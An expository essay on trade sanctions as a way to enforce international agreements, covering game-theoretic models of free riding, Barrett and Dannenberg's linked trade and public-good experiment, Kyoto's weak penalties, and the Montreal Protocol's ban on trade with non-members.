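# Trade sanctions as a way to enforce international agreements

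## Why treaties are hard to enforce and what a trade sanction adds

Trade sanctions are one of the few ways states can enforce international agreements on one another. They are tariffs, import bans or export bans that governments impose on a state for breaking an agreement or not joining it. The best-known example is in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer and bans its members from trading the chemicals it controls with non-members. Governments have used similar measures to protect wildlife and fisheries, economists have proposed them for climate change, and some recent proposals would extend them to AI development.

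Trade sanctions are needed because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and no world government can make a state join or keep its promise. This hardly matters for many treaties. Once states have agreed which radio frequency ships will use for distress calls, for example, nobody gains by using a different one. But it matters a great deal when a treaty asks each state to give something up for a benefit that all of them share, since each state then does best if the others make the sacrifice and it does not.

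### Two states

The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two states, A and B, each choose to cooperate (for example, by cutting pollution) or defect. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does, because defecting gets A 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation*, counts harvesting migratory tuna, protecting the ozone layer and slowing climate change among the problems that resemble this game.

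States deal with each other year after year, though, and repetition can rescue cooperation. Suppose each state cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for ever. Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one, so that with δ = 0.9 a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now. Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 once and 1 in every later period, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

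δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A "period" here is the time the other side needs to notice a breach and respond, so the speed of detection matters as much as patience. A government that gives next year a weight of 0.9 passes the test easily if the other side would catch it within a year. If detection takes seven years, the weight falls to 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 0.48, and the government does better by cheating.

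If a state that defects on a cooperating partner also incurs a one-time penalty of 1 from outside the game, on top of the breakdown that follows, its first-round payoff drops from 5 to 4. The weight it must give to the next period to keep cooperating then falls to (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. With a penalty of 2, defection yields 3, the same as cooperation, so a state gains nothing by defecting even if the two never meet again. With a penalty above 2, defection yields less than cooperation. The basic case for a trade sanction is that it can hold an agreement together when governments are too impatient, or too slow to catch each other cheating, for repetition alone to sustain cooperation.

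### Many states

Most agreements that need enforcing have many members, and many of these agreements supply a global public good, which is a benefit, such as an intact ozone layer, that reaches every state whether or not it contributed. A state that enjoys the benefit without contributing is free riding. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) models this with a simple game in which each contribution gives every state an amount β, while a state that withholds its contribution keeps α for itself. The states face a dilemma when α is larger than β but smaller than N times β, where N is the number of states, because each state does better by withholding even though all would do better if all contributed.

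With their values, α = 5 and β = 2, and ten states, each state gets 20 if all contribute and 5 if none does. A state that free rides on nine contributors gets 5 + 18 = 23, which is 3 more than if it contributed. It gains the same 3 from free riding however many others contribute.

In theory, the threat that worked for two states works even better here. If all ten promise to stop contributing for good once anyone cheats, a cheat gains 3 in the first round and then drops from 20 to 5. A weight of only one sixth on the next round is enough to deter it. But once a state has cheated, the other nine each get 18 if they keep contributing without it and only 5 if they carry out the threat. Punishing the cheat would mean giving up 13 each, every round, so all nine would gain by renegotiating and agreeing to drop the threat. A potential cheat can foresee this. In the two-state game, by contrast, the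 injured party gains by carrying out the threat, since it gets 0 if it keeps cooperating with a partner that defects and 1 if it defects too.

Penalties that are separate from the public good, such as fines or tariffs, avoid this self-harm. But if imposing them costs the punisher anything, each member would rather leave the punishing to another, since deterrence benefits every member.

The ten-state agreement unravels until three members remain, because the same reasoning that tempts the tenth member to leave then tempts the ninth, the eighth and so on. If one of the last three leaves, the other two would get only 4 each by contributing but 5 by giving up, so they would give up, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 6 to 5. No outsider wants to become the fourth member, since it gets 11 outside and would get 8 inside. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by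 leaving and no outsider gains by joining. But it achieves little, since the ten states together earn 95, compared with 50 under no agreement and 200 under full cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg note that with these payoffs the membership stays at three however many states there are.

This pessimism goes back to *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), which assumes that no third party can enforce such treaties. In both of its models, one of them a repeated game whose punishments had to survive renegotiation, agreements did little to improve on the outcome without cooperation when many countries shared the resource. Later work has mostly reached the same result. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of it and reports that without added incentives, typically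 two or three countries join. Some versions of the models produce larger coalitions, but these may consist of countries that contribute little to the common good, or may set modest targets. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) describes a more hopeful variant. If few states joined, they would sign only a short agreement, under which countries invest less in clean technology, and that prospect makes free riding less attractive.

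The number three depends on the payoffs in the model, so it is not a literal prediction. Real treaties often include nearly every state, as the 1992 framework convention on climate change does. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) calls compliance with that convention perfect, but the convention does not require any state to reduce emissions.

### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut emissions by about 5 per cent on average between 2008 and 2012. The United States never ratified it. Russia and other former communist economies joined with caps well above what they were emitting, and China and India joined because the treaty required no cuts from them. Canada ratified a cap 6 per cent below its 1990 emissions. In 2005 it was emitting about 30 per cent above the cap, and it later withdrew.

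Negotiators had agreed on a penalty in 2001. A country that exceeded its cap by 100 tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the following period. Barrett identifies two weaknesses in this penalty. First, under the protocol's Article 18, any penalty with binding consequences required an amendment, which the members had not adopted when he wrote. Second, each country had to consent to its own cap for the following period, so an offender could avoid the penalty by insisting on a generous cap, or accept a tight one and miss it again. Members could also suspend an offender's right to trade emission permits, but excluding a large seller would raise the permit price for compliant buyers, and excluding a large buyer would lower it for compliant sellers.

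*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a conference paper, compares the emissions of participating states with a weighted average of non-participants and detects no effect from either Kyoto or the Paris Agreement of 2015. Using the same method, it finds a sharp fall in HFCs, a family of refrigerant gases, among states in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol and its penalties to those gases. The paper attributes the difference to enforcement. It argues that the only possible penalty for breaching Kyoto was the failure of the whole treaty, which hurts everyone, while Montreal's members can deny something of value to the offender alone. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate enforcement. Kyoto covered emissions from most of the economy, and replacing fossil fuels is a much bigger job than replacing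 one type of refrigerant.

### Whether treaties need penalties at all

One influential school denies that treaties need penalties. Its leading statement, *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993), assumes that states tend to keep their agreements. It presents this as an assumption because nobody can count all the occasions on which states might have broken a treaty and did not. Its reasons are practical. Officials cannot constantly recalculate the national interest, bureaucracies follow rules once the rules exist, and a state has usually bargained its own interests into the text before signing. On this view, breaches come mostly from ambiguous wording, governments' lack of capacity to carry out what they promised, and social or economic change that nobody controls. The paper therefore favours clearer procedures, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. It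 regards sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this the "managerial" school and accept its main finding, that states mostly comply with treaties. But they argue that a high rate of compliance may only show that the treaties require little, because states choose which treaties to sign and avoid the ones they would break. Similarly, a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

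One analysis focuses on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. In its example, two countries each charge a 100 per cent tariff and give the next period a weight of 0.95 relative to the current one. As the agreed tariff cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the deal. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5 per cent reduction, but even permanent retaliation can support a reduction of at most 37.19 per cent.

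The cases Downs and colleagues examine mostly suggest that more ambitious agreements need more enforcement. SALT II, the American–Soviet arms treaty of 1979, had little enforcement and needed little, because it left room for the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was ambitious, and Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 per cent over its announced size, which is hard to blame on vague wording or weak capacity. The most instructive case is oil pollution at sea. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited what tankers could discharge, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. A later agreement, MARPOL, required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became nearly perfect. The managerial school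 also cites this case, because a missing tank is much easier to see than a discharge at night. MARPOL introduced port penalties and made violations easier to detect at the same time, and Downs and colleagues themselves regard the gain in transparency as critical.

They also concede that new ideas, changing prices and domestic politics have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Depth is also hard to measure, because it depends on a guess about what states would have done without the treaty. In 1996 they classed the Montreal Protocol as shallow, but in 2008 Barrett presented it as the model of an enforced treaty.

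Downs and colleagues have the better argument on the narrower question, because good compliance with undemanding treaties does not show that countries would comply with demanding ones without penalties. Canada's record under Kyoto fits their account better than the managerial one. Canada was rich and had a clear numerical target, but the government that ratified the treaty did not adopt the policies needed to meet it. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) suggests why politicians sign weak treaties. In their model, a strong treaty does not help an incumbent win re-election, because either party would comply with it. Under a weak treaty, the sanction is too small to guarantee compliance, so the decision to comply falls to whoever wins the election, which gives voters a reason to choose between the parties.

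### Why trade can carry the penalty

Unlike a public good, trade is something one state can withhold from another. Barrett and Dannenberg describe a trade agreement as a bundle of two-player prisoner's dilemmas, one for each pair of countries. An agreement with ten members has 45 pairs, and a dispute within one pair need not affect the other 44.

The American steel tariffs of 2002 show how a trade sanction can help enforce an agreement. The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panel and appeals body both found the tariffs illegal. When the United States kept them, WTO rules allowed the EU to impose tariffs of its own. The EU planned tariffs on goods including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state, to take effect in December 2003, less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that date. The EU never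 had to carry out its threat because the threat was credible, meaning that the EU would still have wanted to impose the tariffs when the time came. But the process was slow, and the United States benefited from its illegal tariffs in the meantime.

Barrett describes such retaliation as harming only its target, but economists differ in how they model its effect on the country that imposes it. Barrett and Dannenberg assume that each country gains by taxing another's goods. Battaglini and Harstad give a trade restriction as their example of a penalty that the punisher dislikes imposing. Either can be right. A large importer may use a tariff to push down the price it pays to foreign sellers, while a ban on goods that its own factories cannot replace hurts those factories too. When a sanction harms the countries that impose it, each is again tempted to leave punishment to others.

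Linking trade to a public good means using the threat of lost trade to enforce an agreement that is not about trade. In the ten-state example, a free rider gains 3 by staying out, so it would join if staying out meant losing more than 3 in trade. If only members impose the sanction, however, the loss grows with the number of members, so a sanction that works with eight members may fail with two.

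### What the penalty is aimed at

A sanction can target participation, which is joining an agreement, or compliance, which is keeping its rules once inside. Harstad distinguishes the two by timing, since a state decides on membership at the outset but on compliance every day. A state that cheats can also expect the others to keep their promises until they find out, so compliance can be harder to secure. Sanctions need to cover both. A state can join and ignore the rules if only outsiders face a tariff, and it can stay out or leave, as Canada did, if only members who cheat face one. In the model of Grabisch and colleagues, a cost of leaving can enlarge the stable coalition.

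Tougher penalties may not solve the problem, because states that expect enforcement will bargain for weaker obligations. Kyoto showed a similar trade-off between participation and strong obligations. After the United States dropped out, Canada and Japan made their ratification conditional on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land. Granting this credit kept both countries in the treaty but weakened their obligations.

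A trade sanction also differs from a border adjustment, which is a charge on imports that matches a domestic cost such as a carbon price. Suppose a country charges its steelmakers $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and making a tonne of imported steel emitted two tonnes. The adjustment is then $100 per tonne of steel, and the country's own exporters get a matching rebate. The adjustment is meant to stop leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to states that do not restrict it. It is hard to calculate because it depends on how the product was made, and two identical steel bars from the same country may have caused very different emissions. It also leaves most of the free riding in place, because the foreign country still benefits from other countries' emissions cuts and is charged only on the goods it exports.

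A trade sanction can be cruder than a tariff based on the carbon emitted in making a product, because its size only has to match what a country gains from free riding. Barrett thinks the difficulty is making the sanction large enough. More severe punishments tend to be less credible, and a country that considers the agreement unfair may retaliate with its own tariffs.

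## The linked trade and treaty game: a five-country model and its laboratory test

In theory, a trade sanction can bring every state into an agreement without anyone imposing it. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, showed this with a model of identical countries, each of which either abates its pollution or keeps polluting. For full cooperation, the threat to stop trading with non-members must be credible, and the treaty may also need a minimum participation clause, under which it binds nobody until a stated number of states has joined.

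Members have a reason to carry out the threat because of how firms compete. *Forging a global environmental agreement through trade sanctions on free riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2014) describes Barrett's model, in which firms sell the same product in separate national markets and compete imperfectly, so they can earn profits. Firms that must abate have higher costs than firms that may pollute, so a polluting country's firms can take customers from them. Output and pollution then move abroad, which is called leakage. If the members stop trading with the polluters, the members' consumers have fewer suppliers and their exporters have fewer customers, but the leakage stops and their firms win back the home market. Once enough countries have joined, the members can gain more from the ban than they lose.

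In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett considers leakage the main reason the Montreal Protocol's threat of trade sanctions was credible. Leakage discourages a country from acting alone because part of its effort is wasted, but it also gives a group of countries a motive to punish those outside the group.

A sanction that works by threat alone is hard to study because it is never imposed. If a treaty's members never restrict trade, it is hard to tell whether the threat persuaded states to join or they joined for other reasons.

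### Trade and a public good in one game

Barrett and Dannenberg built a simpler model, with N identical countries and no firms or leakage, to find out when linking trade to a public good helps. The public good works as in the ten-state example above, so a country gains α − β by withholding its contribution.

Each pair of countries plays the trade game below, in which each country decides whether to tax the other's goods. A's payoff again comes first.

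| | B sets no tariff | B sets a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **A sets no tariff** | b, b | d, a |
| **A sets a tariff** | a, d | c, c |

The payoffs run from a, the highest, down to d. Free trade gives each country b and a trade war gives each c. A country that imposes a tariff on a partner without facing one in return gets a, and its partner gets d. These payoffs make each pair's game a prisoner's dilemma.

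A linked agreement combines the two games. Its members contribute to the public good, trade freely with one another and tax every non-member. Non-members contribute nothing and trade freely among themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg call this a coercive trade agreement, unlike the familiar preferential kind, in which members lower their tariffs on one another. Because tariffs are already low, governments have more leverage if they threaten to raise them than if they offer contributors lower ones.

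Suppose first that non-members do not tax back. Let k be the number of other countries that have joined, which leaves N − 1 − k that have not. A country that joins gives up α − β by contributing. It gets b instead of d from each of the k members, because they stop taxing it. It also gets a instead of b from each of the remaining non-members, because it now taxes them. Its net gain from joining is therefore

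(b − d)k + (a − b)(N − 1 − k) − (α − β).

The type of game depends on whether a country gains by joining when no others have joined (k = 0) and whether it gains when all others have (k = N − 1).

| Joining first pays if (a − b)(N − 1) > α − β | Joining last pays if (b − d)(N − 1) > α − β | Game | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Prisoner's dilemma | Nobody |
| Yes | No | Chicken | Some countries |
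| No | Yes | Coordination | Everybody or nobody |
| Yes | Yes | Cooperation | Everybody |

In a chicken game, a country wants to join when few others have and to stay out when most have. This would happen here if taxing outsiders were very profitable, since each new member leaves fewer outsiders to tax. But by the conditions in the table, a country that imposes a tariff would then have to gain more than its target loses, which is unlikely because tariffs usually destroy some of the gains from trade. The coordination game matters more for what follows. In it, each country wants to do what enough of the others do, so either everybody joins or nobody does.

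### What retaliation changes

A non-member does better by retaliating against the members' tariffs, because it then gets c from each member instead of the smaller payoff d. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore consider a promise not to retaliate implausible, although the economist William Nordhaus relies on one in his simulations of climate clubs.

Once non-members retaliate, every pair made up of a member and a non-member is in a trade war, and both countries in it get c. The world splits into two camps, and each country trades freely only within its own. The gain from joining becomes

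(b − c)[k − (N − 1 − k)] − (α − β).

The square bracket contains the number of other countries in the agreement minus the number outside it. A country that joins gets free trade with members and a trade war with non-members, so it gains on trade only if more of the other countries are inside the agreement than outside. For joining to be worthwhile, that gain must also make up for the cost of contributing.

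A country that joins alone always loses, both from the trade war it starts with every other country and from its own contribution. That rules out the chicken and cooperation games, in which the first country to join gains. If (b − c)(N − 1) is greater than α − β, the last country outside would rather join than face a trade war with all the others, and the countries are in a coordination game. If it is smaller, even the last country would rather free ride, and linking achieves nothing.

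In the coordination game, the tipping point is the value of k at which the gain from joining is zero:

k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(b − c)).

The first term is half the number of other countries, the point at which the two camps offer equally good trade. The second is the extra support a country needs before better trade covers the cost of its contribution.

Retaliation can remove the incentive to join first. Suppose there are five countries, with α − β = 3, a = 2, b = 1, c = 0 and d = −1. Without retaliation, the first country to join gains 4 by taxing the other four and gives up 3, so it is better off by 1 even if nobody follows. With retaliation, it loses 4 in trade and gives up 3, so it is worse off by 7. A country then gains by joining only if the other four have already joined.

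### Two sets of payoffs

For their experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg chose five countries, α = 5, β = 2 and c = 0. They set b, the value of free trade with one partner, at either 3 or 1. When the issues are not linked, every country gets free trade with all four others regardless of what it contributes. These are one country's payoffs when b = 3:

| Number of others that contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
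|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not linked: contribute | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Not linked: withhold | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Linked: join and contribute | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Linked: stay out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

And these are the payoffs when b = 1:

| Number of others that contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not linked: contribute | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
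| Not linked: withhold | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Linked: join and contribute | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Linked: stay out | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

With linkage and b = 3, the tipping point is 2 + 3/6 = 2.5, so a country gains by joining once three others have joined. It then gets 17 if it joins and 14 if it stays out. With b = 1, the tipping point is 2 + 3/2 = 3.5, so a country gains by joining only if all four others have joined, and the gain is just 1.

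When b = 3, each country gets 22 if all join and 17 if none does, and both outcomes are stable. The danger is that only some countries join. If two join and three stay out, each member gets 7 and each outsider gets 15. The average is 11.8, well below the 17 each would get if none joined.

Staying out is also the safer choice for a country that cannot tell what the others will do. If each of the other four is as likely to join as not, the two camps are equally large on average, so the trade gains and losses cancel out and only the cost of contributing remains. When b = 3, joining brings 12 on average and staying out brings 15. When b = 1, the averages are 8 and 11. A country would prefer to join only if it thought each of the others had more than a 62.5 per cent chance of joining when b = 3, or more than an 87.5 per cent chance when b = 1.

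Joining by mistake is also worse than staying out by mistake. With b = 1, a country that joins alone gets 2 instead of 9, while a country that stays out when the other four join gets 13 instead of 14. A cautious government would therefore stay out, even knowing that universal membership was best for every country, including its own.

### Why minimum participation clauses work

A minimum participation clause removes most of this risk. Suppose b = 3 and the linked treaty takes effect only when three of the five countries have signed. If only one or two sign, nobody has to contribute and trade carries on as before. If three sign, each of the other two does better by joining. It gets 17 rather than 14 if the other stays out, and 22 rather than 13 if the other joins, so all five sign. With b = 1, the threshold has to be four, and the fifth country then joins because it gets 14 rather than 13.

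The threshold has to match the tipping point. If the treaty took effect with two members when b = 3, a third country that expected the others to stay out would get 12 by joining and 15 by staying out, so the two members could be left with 7 each. A threshold of five would prevent this but would let any one country block the agreement.

A threshold of five could in theory secure full cooperation even without trade sanctions, because each country would know that its own refusal would sink the treaty. Its share of the public good would be worth 10 with the treaty and 5 without it. But if one country refused, the other four could still get 8 each by going ahead, so they would be tempted to renegotiate and lower the threshold, as in the ten-state example. Linking trade makes the threshold more robust, because it only has to get the agreement past its tipping point, after which outsiders benefit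 from joining.

States that would like to free ride may still accept a minimum participation clause. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice model countries' choice of threshold and find that they choose a binding one. This threshold sustains an agreement among some but not all of the countries, and they offer this result as an explanation for why most environmental treaties contain such clauses. The Montreal Protocol has one, and Barrett and Dannenberg think its threshold was set with the tipping point in mind.

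A country that signs the linked treaty cannot lose as long as the remaining countries follow their own interests. But if two of them stayed out from spite or confusion when b = 3, the three members would get 12 each, compared with 17 if nobody had cooperated.

### The experiment

Barrett and Dannenberg tested these predictions on 600 undergraduates at two German universities. Each student played with four anonymous partners for 25 rounds. The instructions did not mention trade or public goods. Students had payoff tables and had to answer practice questions correctly before starting. In each round, players handed in a red card to contribute or a black card to withhold, and then saw what the others had done. A player who earned 500 tokens received €20.

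Every group played the first five rounds without linkage. Before each of the four remaining blocks of five rounds, the players voted on whether to link. The value of free trade was high (b = 3) in some groups and low (b = 1) in others, and the voting rule also differed between groups.

Under the unilateral rule, one vote put the whole group into the linked game, and everyone could still play either card. Under the multilateral rule, linking took three votes when b was 3 and four when b was 1. Those who voted for it then had to contribute for the next five rounds, while those who voted against it remained free to choose. This is how a treaty with a minimum participation clause works. Twenty groups played each combination.

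| | b = 3, unilateral | b = 3, multilateral | b = 1, unilateral | b = 1, multilateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that linked at the first vote | 80% | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| Groups that linked at the last vote | 80% | 95% | 75% | 75% |
| Contributions in linked groups, after the first vote | 85% | 98% | 58% | 100% |
| Contributions in linked groups, after the last vote | 94% | 99% | 72% | 100% |
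| Average payoff in linked groups, after the last vote | 21.7 | 21.6 | 12.4 | 14.0 |
| Average payoff in unlinked groups, after the last vote | 17.9 | 18.8 | 9.9 | 10.2 |

The unilateral rule led groups to try linking early, but they often failed to coordinate. With b = 1, all 20 groups linked at the first vote. They then earned 10.8 per player per round, down from 11.3 without linkage in the first block, and fewer than half ever coordinated successfully. But with b = 3, 15 of the 19 groups that linked at some point coordinated well.

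Groups rarely recovered from a failure. In 15 of 18 cases they kept failing in the linked game or gave up on linking. Under the multilateral rule, groups were slower to link, but those that did not link at first often did so later, and groups that linked almost always succeeded.

The difference between 72 and 100 per cent in the last block overstates what the students' own choices achieved. With b = 1, the multilateral rule forced at least four of the five players in a linked group to contribute, so contributions could not fall below 80 per cent. The main finding here is that enough players volunteered to be bound and that the few who remained free also contributed.

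Average earnings across all groups, linked or not, are a fairer test, because groups chose for themselves whether to link. In the last block with b = 1, players earned an average of about 13 per round under the multilateral rule and 11.8 under the unilateral one. The multilateral groups earned significantly more in every block after the first vote, although in most blocks only at the lenient 10 per cent level. With b = 3, the two rules did about equally well, because the unilateral groups' earlier start made up for their failures. The lowest-earning quarter of groups did better under the multilateral rule at both values of b.

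The commitment made the difference. Another 40 groups voted with the same majorities but left everyone free to play either card afterwards, and they earned no more than the unilateral groups. With b = 1, only 40 per cent of them linked at the last vote, compared with 75 per cent when the vote was binding. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that a treaty helps because it assures each member of what the others will do, and that a chance to express a preference is not enough. They compare the non-binding vote to a decision by the members of the UN climate convention to use tariffs, which would not legally oblige anyone to act.

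Under the multilateral rule, students were also more likely to vote for linking if their partners had made small voluntary contributions in the first round.

*The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2022), the journal version, also concludes that the multilateral approach does better and that it needs both a majority and a commitment by that majority. The journal abstract gives no percentages, so the figures above come from the 2019 working paper.

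### Limits of the model and the experiment

The experiment's software enforced the commitment, and no institution can do that for states. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that international law obliges states to keep treaties that are in force, and that their players could leave after five rounds, much as a state can withdraw after giving notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the earliest it could leave was November 2020. But a state that ignores its obligations during the notice period faces only the penalties other states are willing to impose, so the experiment assumes part of what a treaty has to achieve.

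Countries also differ far more than the five players did. Eichner and Pethig studied a threat by all members of a climate agreement to stop all trade with the last country outside it. Their model has two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel or in the damage they suffer. In their numerical examples, the embargo was sometimes unnecessary, sometimes ineffective, and could destabilise an agreement that would have held under free trade. Where it did stabilise an agreement, one group of members always lost by carrying it out, so the threat was not credible. Payments between members could make it credible in some cases. Eichner and Pethig also describe Chui Ying's extension of Barrett's 1997 model to countries that differ from one another, in which sanctions could be credible but could not bring every country into the agreement.

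These results weaken Barrett's 1997 conclusion but do not overturn it. A general embargo is the most expensive sanction available, and members might be more willing to impose a narrower one. But because members differ, a sanction will hurt some more than others, and one important member's reluctance may be enough to undermine it.

The experiment also assumed that trade cooperation was safe. Players in an unlinked group automatically received the full value of free trade, and non-members in a linked group never fought one another. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Climate Change*, a set of slides about the project, Barrett justifies this assumption by the strong appeal of free trade. The assumption leaves out a drawback of linkage that Limão (2002) found in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*. If a government values trade policy and environmental policy independently of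 each other, linking them strengthens cooperation on one but weakens it on the other. This is probably because the threat of retaliation already holds the trade agreement together, so governments that also use it to protect the environment have less of it left for trade.

Finally, the players knew exactly how many partners they needed. Governments would have to guess, since they do not know one another's costs. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* reviews earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups were much less likely to succeed when they were uncertain how much they had to contribute in total. Uncertainty about a tipping point could well have a similar effect.

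### Five conditions for a trade penalty

The model and its test suggest five conditions that a trade penalty must meet to hold an agreement together. The cases in the following sections differ in how many they meet.

1. The penalty must cost a state more than it gains by defecting. In the five-country game, the last country outside loses 12 in trade when b = 3 and 4 when b = 1, against a gain of 3 from free riding. An agreement that asked for a sacrifice of 5 would still hold in the first case but not in the second.

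2. The states that threaten the penalty must want to impose it. This can conflict with making it large enough. Irfanoglu and Sesmero (2011), in *Effectiveness of Trade Sanctions as an Enforcement Mechanism*, simulated an American tariff intended to make China tax greenhouse gas emissions from farming and forestry. With a tax of $100 per tonne of carbon, or about $27 per tonne of carbon dioxide, China preferred to comply only once the tariff reached 21 per cent. But the United States was already harming itself at 10 per cent. A tariff could be both large enough and credible only if the carbon tax was below about $80 per tonne of carbon. The simulation leaves out the benefits of lower emissions, so a smaller tariff might persuade China in practice.

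3. Enough states must start together. A country that goes first in the five-country game gets 2, whatever the value of b, and could have had 17 or 9 by waiting. Real countries differ in size, so the members' share of a target's trade probably matters more than their number. A few large economies might be enough to pass the tipping point.

4. Other states must be able to see a breach. Barrett argues that an agreement strong enough to stop states from staying out will also stop its members from cheating, because the worst a member can do is behave like a non-member, and lesser breaches call for lesser penalties. But staying out is public and cheating may be secret. If a member that cheats for one round gains 3 and risks losing one round of trade, the chance of detection has to be above 25 per cent when b = 3 and above 75 per cent when b = 1.

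5. The target must not be able to blunt the penalty by retaliating or by finding new suppliers. Retaliation raises the tipping point and makes punishment costly for those who impose it. New suppliers, or new factories at home, reduce what the target loses. When b = 3, the last country outside would have to replace three quarters of its lost trade before it could free ride at no net cost. When b = 1, it would have to replace only one quarter.

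A penalty that only partly meets several of these conditions can be much weaker than it looks. Suppose b = 3. If a member could replace half of the trade it would lose by cheating, the penalty would fall from 12 to 6. If it also had an even chance of escaping detection, the expected penalty would fall to 3, equal to the member's gain from cheating.

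## The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members

The members of the Montreal Protocol threatened outsiders with a trade ban, and every state eventually joined, which makes the treaty the most encouraging case for trade sanctions. But members also offered outsiders money, extra time and new technology, so it is hard to tell how much the ban contributed.

The treaty protects the ozone layer, a band of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were rising into this layer and destroying it. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and industry used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols and insulating foam, and to clean electronic circuits. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the main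 official review of the ban's early years, cites an estimate that American goods and services worth $28 billion involved CFCs in 1987.

In September 1987 governments agreed to cut their production and consumption of five CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze those of three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person had ten more years to comply. Later meetings added other chemicals and tightened the limits. Rich members had to stop making and using CFCs by the end of 1995, apart from a few essential uses, and developing members by 2010.

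Under its minimum participation clause, Article 16, the treaty could enter into force on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven states had ratified it and they accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986. The consumption requirement was the harder one to meet. The OECD lists the 1986 consumption of twenty countries and regions, and the United States and the European Community account for 62 per cent of that total. If either had refused to join, nearly all the other large consumers would have had to ratify. So by the time the treaty took effect, its members would already make up most of the market that the trade ban would close to non-members.

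### What Article 4 bans

Article 4 bans trade with non-members. The ban first covered ozone-depleting chemicals and was meant to extend in stages to goods containing them or made with them.

| Goods traded with non-members | Members' obligation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs and halons controlled in 1987 | Ban imports | January 1990 |
| CFCs and halons controlled in 1987 | Ban exports | January 1993 |
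| Listed products containing them | Ban imports | Within a year of May 1992 |
| Products made with them but not containing them | Decide whether a ban was feasible | Members decided in 1993 that it was not |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform | Ban imports and exports | August 1993 |
| HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs | Ban imports and exports | January 2004 |

The original wording of *Article 4*, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, applied the export ban only to developing-country members. Industrialised members faced a similar restraint because the treaty measures consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 they could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If a member made 100 tonnes of CFCs and sold 30 of them to a non-member, its consumption would have counted as 70 tonnes before 1993 and 100 tonnes afterwards. A member near its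 limit could therefore keep those customers only by using less at home, which gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 extended the outright export ban to all members.

The list of products containing CFCs or halons had six categories: vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, aerosols other than medical ones, portable fire extinguishers, insulation panels, and the ingredients of some plastic foams. A member that formally objected to the list did not have to apply the ban.

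Extending the ban to goods made using CFCs would have affected a much larger share of world trade, because manufacturers used the chemicals to make products as varied as electronics and frozen food. In 1993 the treaty's technical panel reported that detecting traces of CFCs in finished goods would be very expensive where it was possible. CFCs used to clean a circuit board, for instance, left nothing to detect. The panel advised against the ban and the members agreed, but they asked it to review the question regularly.

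Under Article 4, members must also discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals, and they may not provide new subsidies, aid or export credits for equipment that would help a non-member produce them. These rules make it harder for a state to escape the ban by building its own factories.

A state can avoid the trade ban without joining the treaty. Under paragraph 8, members may trade with a non-member if their meeting finds that the state fully complies with the treaty's controls and the state has supplied data to prove it. The ban is therefore aimed at free riding rather than refusal to join.

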